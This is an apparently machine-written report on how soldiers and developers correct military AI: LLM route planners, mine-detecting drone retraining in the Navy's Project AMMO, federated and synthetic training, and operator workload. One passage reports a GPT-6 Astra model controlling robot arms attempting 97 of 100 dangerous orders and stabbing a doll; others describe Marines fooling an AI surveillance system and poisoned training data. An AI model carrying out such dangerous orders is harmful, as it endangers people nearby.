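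But a verbal instruction can be ambiguous, whereas the planner's weight *w* has only one meaning. A soldier might say "Stay off the road" because it is mined, in which case the robot mustn't even cross it, or because drones are watching it, in which case a quick crossing might be fine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary from November 2026, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wanted. So a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it will interpret a hurried order.

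Soldiers also cannot count on the machine to refuse a bad order. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports that Robocurve gave the first GPT-6 Astra control of a pair of robot arms and 100 plainly dangerous instructions. It attempted 97 of them and refused none. When it was told to stab "the thing that is not bread", with a loaf of bread and a baby doll on the table, it stabbed the doll in 17 of 20 trials.

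Fluent answers make these errors harder to catch. *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reviews research which found that people regard robots that can hold a two-way exchange as more intelligent and more collaborative. Operators may therefore trust a robot's driving more than they should because it talks well. COA-GPT has a similar weakness. Its prompt requires the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so a bad plan also comes with a justification.

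Operators can check a machine's plan better by looking at a map of the commands it is about to carry out than by reading its description of them. The U.S. Army's *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, guidance on two Army AI tools, requires a subject matter expert to check every answer. If the program drafts a plan in ten seconds and an officer needs half an hour to verify it, planning takes half an hour.

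### Making a correction last

A comment to a language model becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes its next answer, but it doesn't change the model's weights. If the next session starts from the original prompt, the comment is gone, and the model may repeat the mistake with a different officer.

A correction made for one mission often should not be kept for later ones. The first comment in the COA-GPT test sent both friendly aviation units against enemy aviation, which suited that battle. As a permanent rule, it would send helicopters after enemy aircraft on every mission, even into heavy air defences. Before saving a correction, someone has to decide whether it applies to this mission or all of them.

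If an instruction should last and someone can state it exactly, it can become a rule. Suppose engineers find that a bridge cannot carry a tank. A planner could add a sentence about the bridge to the standing prompt in a minute, but a language model can overlook an instruction or fail to carry it out. When Artificial Analysis told models that a dish was fragile, seven of them still broke it at least once. It is safer to put the weight limit in the map data and have ordinary software reject any plan that exceeds it. A unit could do this itself if the program had a field for the limit, but would otherwise need a specialist or the developer.

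Written notes can also pass on more general lessons. In the humanoid benchmark, each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself, which it then used in rooms with different layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong doesn't report how the models did without their notes, so it's unclear how much the notes helped.

Rules become harder to maintain as they accumulate. Goecks and colleagues recall that the rule-based systems of the 1980s became impossible to maintain because each new rule could interact unpredictably with the old ones. "Avoid the valley" and "never cross open ground in daylight" are each sensible, but together may leave a convoy with no route. Each saved rule should therefore have an author, a reason and an expiry date, so that someone can safely delete it later.

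Some corrections don't fit into a rule. For example, a soldier may keep telling a robot that it is following the squad too closely, but the right distance depends on speed, dust, light and whether anyone is shooting. In that case, each correction is more useful as a training example, stored with the sensor data, what the robot did and what the soldier wanted. Once there are enough examples, a specialist can retrain the model, though the change will take hours or days.

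Training data are also necessary when the machine can't recognise what the order refers to. "Ignore the tarpaulins" will stop a drone from reporting tarpaulins as tanks only if its target recognition model can already tell them apart. If it can't, someone has to supply pictures to train it.

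## Retraining what the machine recognises

A target recognition model detects objects of military interest in camera, sonar or other sensor data and gives each one a label and a score, such as "mine, 0.83". The machine raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold, which an operator can change in seconds. But if the model gives a fish trap a higher score than a mine, any threshold low enough to raise an alarm for the mine will also raise one for the trap, so somebody has to retrain the model on new pictures.

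### Why models fail in new places

A network trained on labelled pictures may come to rely on any feature that separated targets from other objects in those pictures, even one that is useless elsewhere. Side-scan sonar, for example, uses echoes to build a picture of the seabed, where objects standing on the bottom cast shadows. On flat sand, a rounded shape with a sharp shadow is often man-made, so a network could find mines there using little else. The same network would flag many boulders as mines on a rocky bottom.

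AI developers call it distribution shift when the images a machine receives no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. When the US Navy moved a set of mine-hunting underwater drones to a different area, their vision software began to report mines that weren't there, according to *DIU and CDAO* (Beck and Plumb, 2025). Douglas Beck was then director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and Radha Plumb was the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Another DIU official, Alex Campbell, told Bloomberg in 2024 that the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that the AI also has to keep up with changes in the enemy's tactics.

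A new background tends to cause false alarms, while a change in the target tends to cause misses. A model trained on summer pictures of tanks may miss the same tanks under snow or a new pattern of netting. It gives them low scores because they don't look much like those in its training pictures, so the operator sees no alarm and has no reason to suspect a problem.

People can also evade a model by moving in ways its training images didn't include. West and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. A human guard would have been curious about a moving box. The system had no examples of people moving like this, so it did not classify the Marines as human.

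West and colleagues argue that the Marines would have failed on later days if someone had retrained the model on the missed detections. That is plausible for the boxes and somersaults, but nobody tested it, and the Marines could have invented something else overnight. The story comes from press reports, and the article does not give the number of Marines or attempts, so it shows that a model can have such gaps but not how often they matter.

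### Collecting and labelling the mistakes

Updating a recognition model takes seven steps: capturing its mistakes, labelling them, retraining, comparing the new model with the old one, compressing it to fit the device, installing it, and monitoring it. The Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which keeps the models on underwater drones up to date, covers all seven. Operators do most of the work at the beginning and end of the cycle, and specialists do most of it in between.

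False alarms are the easy mistakes to capture because sailors already review the drones' images to tell fish traps from explosives. Each alarm a sailor rejects can become a training example if the software saves the decision with the image.

Misses are much harder to find, because they produce no alarm for anyone to reject. In the Marines' exercise, the people who got through could tell the engineers, but an enemy would not. A crew can look for misses by checking some of the images where the model found nothing, or by sending the drone over dummy mines in known positions. If sailors check only the alarms, the new data will contain plenty of fish traps and hardly any overlooked mines. Retraining on that data alone would probably make the model less likely to raise an alarm for anything, including mines.

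Retraining also requires getting the data off the drone. DIU's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry for one of the project's tools, lists efficient data transfer among the requirements, along with monitoring, rapid retraining and fitting models to particular hardware. On a long mission, a drone can record far more data than a weak radio link can carry. Specialists can write a rule that selects the most useful images, such as those that scored close to the alarm threshold, but this rule will leave out an image of a mine that scored near zero.

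To label an image, a person marks where the object is and names it. Operators are often better at this than engineers because they know what a half-buried mine looks like, though they may need a diver or a camera to identify an unclear sonar contact. Specialists write the labelling rules and check that people follow them. Courtney (2026) warns in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that if one US service tries to adapt another's model using data with different labels or file formats, the work breaks down before retraining can begin.

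### Retraining and comparing

Specialists usually retrain the model on a mixture of old and new pictures. The old ones help the model keep its existing abilities, and the specialists have to check the new ones for any that an enemy has planted.

The number of new pictures needed for retraining depends on the model and on how unfamiliar the target is. In GovCIO Media's undated article *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a Navy official named Haase said that learning from one example, or very few, was "not the world we live in at the moment". Haase's developers needed data that someone had already stored and labelled. Beck and Plumb wrote in 2025 that their offices were looking at two ways to reduce the labelling. One is to start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general visual features from a huge collection of pictures. The other is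 self-supervision, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by, for instance, filling in hidden parts of an image.

The specialists then run the old and new models on the same test pictures, which neither model has trained on. Some should come from the new area and some from the old ones. The pictures from the old areas are for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. Beck and Plumb expect companies to deliver test data for this purpose along with their models. Courtney cites a Pentagon manual that requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well by memorising the answers.

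Operators should have a say at this point too, because the comparison often requires a judgment about which mistakes the unit can better afford.

### A better detector with less reliable alarms

Suppose that a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 20 are mines and 980 are harmless. Retraining raises the share of mines it detects from 60 to 90 percent, but the share of harmless objects that set off an alarm also rises, from 2 to 4 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

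| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mines detected | 12 | 18 |
| Mines missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | about 20 | about 39 |
| All alarms | about 32 | about 57 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 38% | 31% |

The new model finds six more mines, yet a sailor who goes through its alarms will find it wrong more often than before. Harmless objects outnumber mines by 49 to 1, so an increase of two percentage points in the false alarm rate adds about 20 alarms, while an increase of 30 points in the detection rate adds only six. In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are mines, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate,

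share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If only two of the 1,000 objects were mines, the share of the new model's alarms that were real mines would fall to about 4 percent, even though the model had not changed. A test range with many dummy mines will therefore make the alarms look more trustworthy than they are at sea.

The new model is probably the better choice for clearing a shipping lane, because a missed mine can sink a ship while a false alarm means another look. On an armed drone that attacks whatever it recognises, the extra false alarms could lead to attacks on farm vehicles, so the unit might reasonably keep the old model.

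The unit may not have to accept the extra alarms. Specialists can raise the new model's threshold until it gives false alarms on only 2 percent of harmless objects, matching the old model. If it still detects 80 percent of the mines, it finds 16 with about 20 false alarms, which is clearly better than the old model. If it detects only 60 percent, the retraining may have achieved little more than lowering the old model's threshold would have. The test should also include many more than 20 mines, because with only 20, each mine changes the detection rate by five percentage points.

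### Getting the new model onto the drone

Specialists train models on powerful computers, but the drone carries a small one. They can shrink a model by storing each weight as an 8-bit number instead of a 32-bit one, which reduces a network with 25 million weights from 100 megabytes to 25. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, the smaller file takes a little over three minutes to send instead of 13. They also compile the model, translating it into instructions for the drone's chip. Latent AI's *Faster Threat Detection* describes the company's tool for this step of Project AMMO. Rounding the weights can change some scores, so the specialists should repeat the comparison with the compressed model.

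Sailors once had to take a drone out of the ocean to install a new model. By 2024, the Navy could send the model remotely when the drone surfaced, according to Bloomberg. The drone still has to surface because radio barely travels through seawater. Operators need to know which version is on board and what has changed. They may also have to wait for approval, since authorising software for the services' networks usually takes three to six months or more, according to Courtney.

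Monitoring begins once the drone is back at work. DIU's *Fiddler Labs* describes a tool that detects data drift in images. Such tools generally convert each image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance, then compare the new lists with those from the training pictures. If a group of images has no counterpart in the training data, a specialist can check whether they show a new mine, a new kind of fish trap or a dirty lens. The tool can flag these images before anyone has labelled them. But pictures can look different without the model doing any worse, and a new mine that resembles a rock in the training pictures may cause no measurable drift.

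Operators can help measure the model's miss rate by checking a random sample of the objects that raised no alarm. In the invented example, the new model raises no alarm for about 943 objects, two of which are mines, so a sailor would have to check roughly 470 objects for each mine found. The checking is slow, and becomes slower as the model misses fewer mines. Using dummy mines takes less work, provided they look like the real ones.

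### Project AMMO, from six months to a few days

When the underwater drones began raising false alarms, the Navy had no quick way to retrain them. Beck and Plumb write that a commercial developer would have expanded the training set, retrained and retested the model, and sent out an update. But the Pentagon keeps its data on separate secure networks, so people had to fly hard drives from place to place, and an update took six months. The Navy had also tied software updates to hardware maintenance, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by Domino Data Lab, one of the project's contractors.

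In autumn 2022, DIU signed prototype agreements with five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. They supplied tools for machine learning operations (MLOps), the work of tracking, testing and updating models already in use. Other organisations build the recognition models. Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, names the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the marine software company SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

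The main test came in autumn 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, said that the project collected sensor data there, trained new models to recognise a wider range of threats, and returned the updated models to operators. Edwards reports that the tools cut the time needed to update the drones' models by 97 percent. A cut of that size would reduce six months to between five and six days, which agrees with Beck and Plumb's "just a few days" and with the "less than one week" that a DIU project leader gave Bloomberg.

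The contractor reports larger improvements than DIU. Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino* reports that the time to install a model fell from six months to six days, and the time to retrain one fell from 12 months to six days. DIU reports a single improvement, from six months to a few days. DIU's figure is safer to use because DIU wasn't selling the software, although it had its own reasons to want the project to look successful.

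Neither organisation says when it starts timing an update. If timing starts when developers receive the data, it excludes the time sailors need to notice a problem and record enough examples. The published accounts also give no detection or false alarm rates for the old and new models, so they show that updates became faster but not that the updates made the drones much better at finding mines.

Campbell reported that the time needed to search the seabed for mines had halved, and that missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. However, these gains come at least partly from having software examine the images at all. A model that the Navy updated only twice a year might have produced many of them, at least until the drones moved somewhere new.

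The Navy was satisfied enough to spend more. The original companies' contracts were worth up to $7.5 million in total. In 2025, Domino won $16.5 million through a Pentagon programme for buying new technology quickly, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, and the project began to expand beyond mines. In late April 2026, Domino won another contract, worth up to $99.7 million, while the Navy was trying to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

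In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), a Reuters report on that contract, Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said that if the Navy had drones in the Baltic Sea that had learned to recognise Russian mines, it could use the software to have them ready for Iranian mines in the strait "in a week rather than a year". This is the company's hypothetical example, and the report includes no results from the strait. The Navy would also need recordings of Iranian mines, or good imitations of them, to retrain the drones.

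Developers have since made bolder claims about retraining speed. In April 2026, the software company Striveworks (2026) announced that it had retrained models within hours during a Navy demonstration involving several vessels and sea states. The press release gives no accuracy figures.

### Sailors or developers

Developers do the retraining in Project AMMO, while sailors run the drones, review the images and use the updated models. Domino says three contracted teams used its software to retrain and deploy models, and DIU says the Arize tool lets "developers" sort data to find new targets. Ford says the project places a lasting capability "in the hands of the warfighter", but sailors receive better models without the means to make them.

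A crew whose drone gives false alarms about a new kind of fish trap therefore can't correct the model itself. The crew can raise the threshold, put up with the false alarms, or send data to the developers and wait for an updated model. If the link to the developers fails, the crew will have to keep using the old model.

This division of labour makes some sense for mines. A mine usually stays where it is, and an enemy needs time to design and lay a new type, so an update that takes six days can stay useful for months. On land, however, troops can change their camouflage in an afternoon. Six days is also twice the longest update time that West and colleagues consider acceptable.

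### The US Army's work with one unit

The US Army calls this technology aided target recognition. Software points out possible targets, and a soldier decides what they are. The Army's C5ISR Center, which develops sensors and communications, previously concentrated on ground vehicles. According to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, it has since begun putting the software on small drones for infantry squads. The drones are meant to find and report threats without a soldier having to fly them and watch their video constantly.

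The centre also tested the software with an operational unit and adapted it for new drone missions using the soldiers' feedback, according to ExecutiveGov. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was to follow. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the centre, said the experiments show what works for "rapid AiTR adaptation to meet emerging mission demands". (AiTR stands for aided target recognition.)

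As in Project AMMO, engineers made the changes. The report doesn't name the unit or explain whether the soldiers supplied labelled pictures or only opinions. The difference matters because a comment such as "It keeps missing vehicles under trees" helps an engineer decide which pictures to collect, while 500 labelled pictures of vehicles under trees can go straight into retraining. The report also gives no figures for how long the changes took or how much they helped, so the speed of this work can't yet be compared with the Navy's.

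The two programmes seem to differ in emphasis. Project AMMO is built around quick repair after a model fails, while the Army talks more about training a model on varied targets, including hidden and camouflaged ones, in many environments so that it fails less often. In the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*, Donnelly, a member of the centre's team, describes going to the field with soldiers to collect data from real targets, so that the algorithm will work in a wide range of conditions by the time soldiers receive it.

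Broad training is particularly valuable for a squad, which may have no time to send pictures back. But it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A model trained on pictures from a dozen climates would probably still have failed to detect the Marines in their cardboard boxes if every person in those pictures was walking upright.

### Ukrainian drones and new camouflage

In Ukraine in 2022, volunteer engineers used soldiers' pictures of new Russian camouflage to retrain drones within days. This is the closest of these examples to adaptation under fire. West and colleagues describe the soldiers as improvised systems integrators, but the volunteers did the retraining, so the division of labour was much the same as in the US Navy. The main difference was that the soldiers dealt directly with the engineers, without a procurement office in between.

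The evidence for the story is thin. West and colleagues don't identify the unit, the drone or the volunteers, and although they write that the patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions, they give no detection rates. They cite two works on Ukraine's military AI in general, a December 2024 Reuters article about collecting war data to train models and a 2025 CSIS study, both published more than two years after the events. The case usefully describes how soldiers and engineers can work together, but the evidence doesn't support treating "within days" as a measurement comparable with the Navy's.

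Even successful retraining could soon be out of date. Once the drones recognise a camouflage pattern, the enemy has a reason to change it again. If the enemy needs three days to introduce a new pattern and the engineers need five to retrain the drones, the drones will always be trained on old patterns. If the engineers need only one day, the drones will work for two days out of three. Retraining a day faster may therefore help more than another percentage point or two of accuracy in the laboratory.

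### Learning together without sharing pictures

A dozen units may each have a few pictures of the same new decoy. Combining them would give a good training set, but secrecy rules may forbid it, and the radio links may be too slow. Federated training lets the units share changes to the model instead of the pictures.

A central computer sends every unit the same model. Each unit trains its copy on its own labelled pictures, then returns the changed weights and keeps the pictures. The central computer averages the weights, usually giving more influence to units with more pictures:

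*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + …) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + …),

where *w*₁ is a weight after training at the first unit and *n*₁ is that unit's number of pictures. It sends the averaged model back, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. A unit with 300 pictures moves it to 0.58, and a unit with 100 pictures moves it to 0.42. The average is (300 × 0.58 + 100 × 0.42) / 400 = 0.54. The shared weight therefore rises by half as much as the first unit's did, although the second unit's fell. If both units are fighting the same enemy on similar ground, the difference between their results may be mostly noise, which averaging reduces. If one is in snow and the other in a desert, the shared model may suit neither very well. Each could then train the shared model a little further on its own pictures before using it.

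The returned weights take up about as much space as the model, which is far less than hours of video. But every unit needs a computer that can train the model and people who can label pictures consistently. Engineers at the centre can't check the pictures for labelling mistakes, and a hostile or captured unit could send back harmful changes. The weights may also reveal something about the pictures used to train them, so an army would still have to protect the weights.

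*Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones. According to Domino, Project AMMO instead uses a central system on a secure government cloud, where several contractors' teams use the same software without exposing their data to one another. Training centrally is simpler if the drones can get their data ashore.

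### Artificial pictures of real mines

If an enemy introduces a mine that nobody has photographed at sea, a developer can make artificial training examples, known as synthetic data. For a camera, the developer might build a three-dimensional model of the mine from intelligence drawings and render it on thousands of simulated seabeds, varying the angle, the light, the murkiness of the water and the depth of sand over the mine. For sonar, the software has to simulate echoes instead of light. Because the software places every mine, it can label the examples automatically, and nobody has to draw boxes around the mines by hand.

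Operators can make the result more realistic. In Robinson's example, a crew could survey a part of the strait that the Navy had already cleared, and developers could insert artificial mines into those recordings. The sand, rocks and fish traps would be real, which would also give the model plenty of examples of the local objects most likely to cause false alarms.

A network trained on artificial pictures may learn features of the simulation instead of those of real mines. If the artificial mines have slightly cleaner edges than anything else in the picture, for example, the network may learn to detect clean edges. It would then do very well on artificial test pictures but miss a real mine with weed growing on it. Even if the developers trained the network entirely on artificial recordings, they would still need some real ones to test it. Sailors could make these by laying a recovered mine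 or an accurate replica on the local seabed and passing over it with the drone.

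## Designing the soldier's part in the loop

Every method of adaptation depends on somebody noticing that the machine is doing something wrong, and in the field most people are already busy. Suppose a supply robot follows a squad too closely along a track while its operator is looking at another screen. The soldier in front of the robot can see the problem but has no controls. If designers give that soldier a button, they must decide whether a press changes the robot's behaviour at once or only marks the moment for later. They must also decide whether the operator can cancel a press, what the operator's display shows, and how the squad will find out whether the robot has learned to keep back.

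These choices depend mostly on how much attention the unit can spare, and the US Army expects to have less of it.

### Fewer soldiers than machines

In a 2023 briefing, Lane and Rexwinkle compared the Abrams tank's crew of four with less than one soldier per system in formations built around the Next Generation Combat Vehicle, the Army's planned family of crewed and robotic vehicles. A traditional tank platoon has 16 soldiers, and they put the new one at 12 to 14, with six robotic ground vehicles. The ratio falls below one only because they also count drones and software agents as systems. They expect the number of machines to keep growing, while the number of soldiers may shrink further.

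Nobody in such a platoon can sit and watch one machine, but researchers have tested most teaching methods that way. Each person in the GUIDE study rated one agent and had nothing else to do. Lane and Rexwinkle want the Army to reduce the burden of control and oversight without making performance worse, and to use soldiers' ordinary actions to adapt the machines. Those goals favour methods that learn from what soldiers have to do anyway.

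### When teaching costs more attention than it saves

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, an ARL report, describe two measures of how much attention a machine needs. Neglect time is how long it can work without any, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it when it does need help. A common estimate of how many machines one person can supervise is

*N* = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

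If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs help for one, a soldier could in theory look after ten of them. If the soldier has to watch and rate the robot continuously while it learns, neglect time is zero and *N* is 1, so teaching the robot takes as much of the soldier's time as driving it would.

A lesson can still be worthwhile if it is short and its effect lasts. Suppose a robot needs six minutes of help an hour, and half an hour of ratings, about as long as the Jackal experiment took, would cut that to a hypothetical three. The robot must then work for ten hours before the soldier recovers the time spent teaching it. If the unit moves after six hours to ground where the lesson no longer helps, the lesson will have taken more of the soldier's time than it saved.

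A takeover takes less extra time than rating because the soldier had to rescue the robot anyway. The only added time is for driving it back and showing it a better way. If that takes three minutes and brings the same improvement as the ratings, the soldier recovers the time in an hour. Copying a change to other machines also helps recover the time sooner. If six robots had the same fault, soldiers would recover the half-hour spent on ratings in an hour and 40 minutes.

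The arithmetic understates the burden of teaching because it treats all minutes as equal. Looking at a screen for a minute carries little risk in an assembly area, but it could get a soldier killed on a road under enemy observation. Barnes and colleagues add that neglect and interaction times are useful only when demands for attention are predictable, and in combat they often aren't. Ten robots that each need help for one minute in ten may all get stuck at the same ford and need help at once.

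### During the mission, at a halt or afterwards

A unit can teach a machine while the machine is working, during a pause, or in the review after the mission. Researchers have mostly tested these options one at a time, so the comparison below rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

| | During the mission | At a halt | In the review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Competes with the mission | A few minutes, while others keep watch | More available, but competes with sleep and planning |
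| Delay before the soldier corrects the machine | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
| What the soldier knows | What is happening now, but not how it will turn out | Recent events and some of their results | The outcome, with replays from several viewpoints |
| What is missing | The wider picture | Details that nobody noted | Anything the sensors did not record, and reasons people have forgotten |

Only a correction made during the mission can prevent harm on that mission, but it may be mistaken. A robot that leaves the track might be wandering, or it might be avoiding a ditch that the operator can't see. The squad will know which by evening, but by then the robot may have made the same mistake 20 times.

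Designers could split the job into three steps. During the mission, one press would save the last 30 seconds of video and sensor data and, if necessary, stop the robot. At the next halt, the soldier would add a few words, such as "too close, dust hid the lead man". In the evening, someone would turn the saved moments into demonstrations, ratings or a new limit. This requires only one press during the mission, but the robot learns nothing until the evening, so somebody has to manage the fault until then.

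A machine that asks for help when it is uncertain can do some of the noticing, but not when it is confidently wrong.

### Taking control without changing the policy

Adjustable autonomy lets a person change, during the mission, how much the machine does by itself. The operator might take manual control or call a "play", a routine that designers have prepared in advance. Neither action by itself changes the machine's policy. After a soldier steers a robot through a doorway, the robot will fail in the same way at the next one unless it adapts, which requires software that records the takeover and uses it to change the robot's settings.

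Confusingly, Barnes and colleagues use "adaptive" in yet another sense, to describe a system that automatically shifts work between person and machine when it detects an emergency or an overloaded operator. The operator agrees to the rules before the mission. One missile-defence scheme they describe lets the operator override the automation until a critical moment, after which the defences fire automatically.

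The same joystick movement can steer a robot or teach it, so an operator needs to know whether the software is recording a lesson. Suppose a soldier steers a robot off the track to get round a casualty. If the robot learns from this, it may start leaving the track even when the way is clear. A "don't learn from this" switch would prevent the mistake, though a hurried operator might forget to use it. Keeping such recordings out of training until somebody has confirmed them would be safer.

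To take over, an operator must also quickly understand what the machine is doing. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025), a display with indicators that summed up the situation helped people react faster when they switched between levels of autonomy. It also reduced their mental workload and made them more confident in their own awareness of the situation. That confidence could be misplaced, so the faster reactions are the most useful of these results to a designer.

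Researchers still know little about when the level of autonomy should change. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues introduce a simulation called STAR-SKY in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* to study how the level should depend on workload, fatigue, trust and other factors. So far they have presented only pilot data.

### Who gets what job

In *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*, Metcalfe, Perelman and colleagues (2021) object to a common method that would settle most of these decisions once, at the design stage. Designers list the tasks, ask whether a person or a machine is better at each, and assign them accordingly. Lane and Rexwinkle, who cite the article, summarize this method as "Who gets what job?"

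That approach assumes that each side's ability is fixed. Metcalfe and colleagues say ability varies with the certainty of the information, the time available to respond, and the complexity of the task. In route planning, for example, software will probably beat a tired lieutenant when the map is fresh and there are ten vehicles to coordinate. If the map is a week old and a villager has just mentioned mines, the lieutenant may do better. Permanently assigning the task to either would be wrong some of the time. It would also miss what the two could do together, such as having the lieutenant mark doubtful roads and the software plan around them.

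Soldier-led adaptation strengthens the argument, because every retraining changes what the machine is good at. If a crew must check every detection because the old model confused fish traps with mines, somebody should reconsider that rule once the model has improved. Lane and Rexwinkle want designers to treat the interaction between soldiers and machines as a relationship that develops over time.

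Fixed roles have good practical advantages, though. Soldiers can practise them until they need little thought, and under fire everyone knows who is doing what. Following roles that keep changing takes attention. Revising the roles between missions would keep most of the benefits of both fixed and flexible roles. The article by Metcalfe and colleagues is theoretical, so it gives reasons for flexible roles but doesn't measure how much they help.

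Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, try to describe how such a relationship would develop. In co-learning, people and AI adapt to each other as they work. Their model has four dimensions:

- **Adjustable autonomy**, which changes with the state of the mission, the system's confidence and the uncertainty of the surroundings.
- **Multi-layered control**, meaning continuous oversight, monitoring and accountability.
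- **Bidirectional feedback**, through which person and machine exchange reasons, doubts and what they have learned.
- **Collaborative decision-making**, in which proposals come with a level of confidence and a rationale.

The model turns these into six quantities that affect one another: human expertise, AI competence, shared awareness of the situation, trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental load. In the paper's example, authority changes at the rate

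0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

With the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI's authority begins to rise. If trust collapses or uncertainty grows enough, the rate becomes negative and authority falls.

The evidence is one computer simulation of a hypothetical attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city. No person or working AI system took part. In the scenario, an officer and an AI program have an hour to judge whether the military advantage justifies the expected harm to civilians. Trust and authority rise for about 30 minutes and then collapse, and the balance is acceptable for only 44 percent of the hour. Maathuis and Cools regard the model as effective partly because it withdraws authority under uncertainty, in line with doctrine, but it does so because they wrote that rule into the equation.

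Maathuis and Cools explain that delegating work to the AI relieves the person, but their printed workload equation makes mental load grow faster as the AI's authority rises. This may be a misprint. But for a platoon with less than one soldier per machine, the effect of delegation on workload matters most, and measuring it takes experiments with people.

### Correcting five drones instead of flying them

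*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared the workload of controlling machines with that of correcting them. In the simulation, five drones defended an airport against one enemy drone. A participant selected a drone on a map and clicked on points for it to fly to. These commands overrode the drone's own.

Eleven people completed the study. Most had experience with games and AI but not with drones or defence. In the first round, each person controlled all five drones for 30 to 40 short battles. In the second, trained agents flew the drones and the person stepped in to correct them. After each round, participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on six kinds of workload. They reported less mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when correcting the agents than when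 controlling the drones themselves, and thought they had performed better. Physical demand did not differ significantly.

The corrected flights were also better for training new agents. Islam and colleagues used 500 winning examples of one kind or another to help train them. Agents that learned from corrected flights passed an 80 percent success rate within 1,000 practice battles, whereas agents without examples needed at least 3,500. Corrected flights also worked better than 500 flights by the trained agents alone, so the human corrections had helped. A likely reason is that the corrected flights were more varied, covering more of the airspace than flights by either people or agents alone.

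Practice could explain part of the improvement in workload, because everyone controlled the drones first and corrected them second. The drones were also already competent in the second round, whereas participants did everything themselves in the first. The study therefore shows that supervising competent drones is easier than flying five by hand, but not that correcting bad ones is easy, and a unit would most want to teach its machines when they are performing badly. Participants could also pause the simulation, which operators couldn't do during a real attack on an airport.

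Simulated work may differ from real work in other ways. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) reviews experiments that compared the two. In some, trust differed at first but converged with experience. Differences in workload went in both directions, so no simple correction would turn a simulator score into a field estimate. Simulators are still useful for training supervisors because they can show failures too dangerous to stage with real robots, and participants who saw such failures monitored the robots more robustly.

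### Soldiers' views on intelligent weapons

Soldiers' views are known mainly from surveys. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 130 soldiers, most of them American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some answered after exercises and others online. In four questionnaires, 88 people wrote free-text answers about autonomous lethal weapons, 140 rated statements about battlefield robots, and groups of 22 and 10 stated how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output.

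Soldiers' opinions on lethal weapons ranged from never using them to letting the AI identify and engage targets itself. They were more comfortable with AI for detection and surveillance. They expected the machines to reduce their workload, but some also indicated that a person would have to stay close and be extra vigilant to make sure the system was working correctly. If that proves right, supervising the machines will take attention that soldiers in the new formations can't spare.

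Respondents also doubted that the machines could cope with unexpected situations. They wanted a weapon to have an emergency stop and to show its status, its output and how it reached that output. On average they asked for 70 to 80 percent confidence before acting, but Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered those questions.

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) reports that soldiers most often asked for a weapon that was simple, reliable and did not slow the unit down. They wanted control over lethality, provided it was not burdensome, and one respondent advised, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They preferred joysticks, game-style controllers and visual displays, and were sceptical of voice commands in the chaos of battle.

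These preferences fit teaching by takeover better than teaching by spoken instruction, at least in contact with the enemy. Typed or spoken comments could work when the unit has halted. But the surveys covered weapons and robots in general, and none of the published findings concerns teaching a machine. Many answers were speculative, which is why Mezzacappa and colleagues want respondents to use a specific system before answering future questions.

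Barnes and colleagues describe a small experiment in which nine Israeli forces veterans with combat experience played ground commanders directing a surveillance drone, while another person stood in for the drone's software. They communicated by marking up images on a display. Combining recent snapshots with permanent landmarks proved a workable way to exchange tactical information. Operators could also use marked images to make corrections, much as they do by drawing on a map in COA-GPT.

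### Reviewing the mission on a screen

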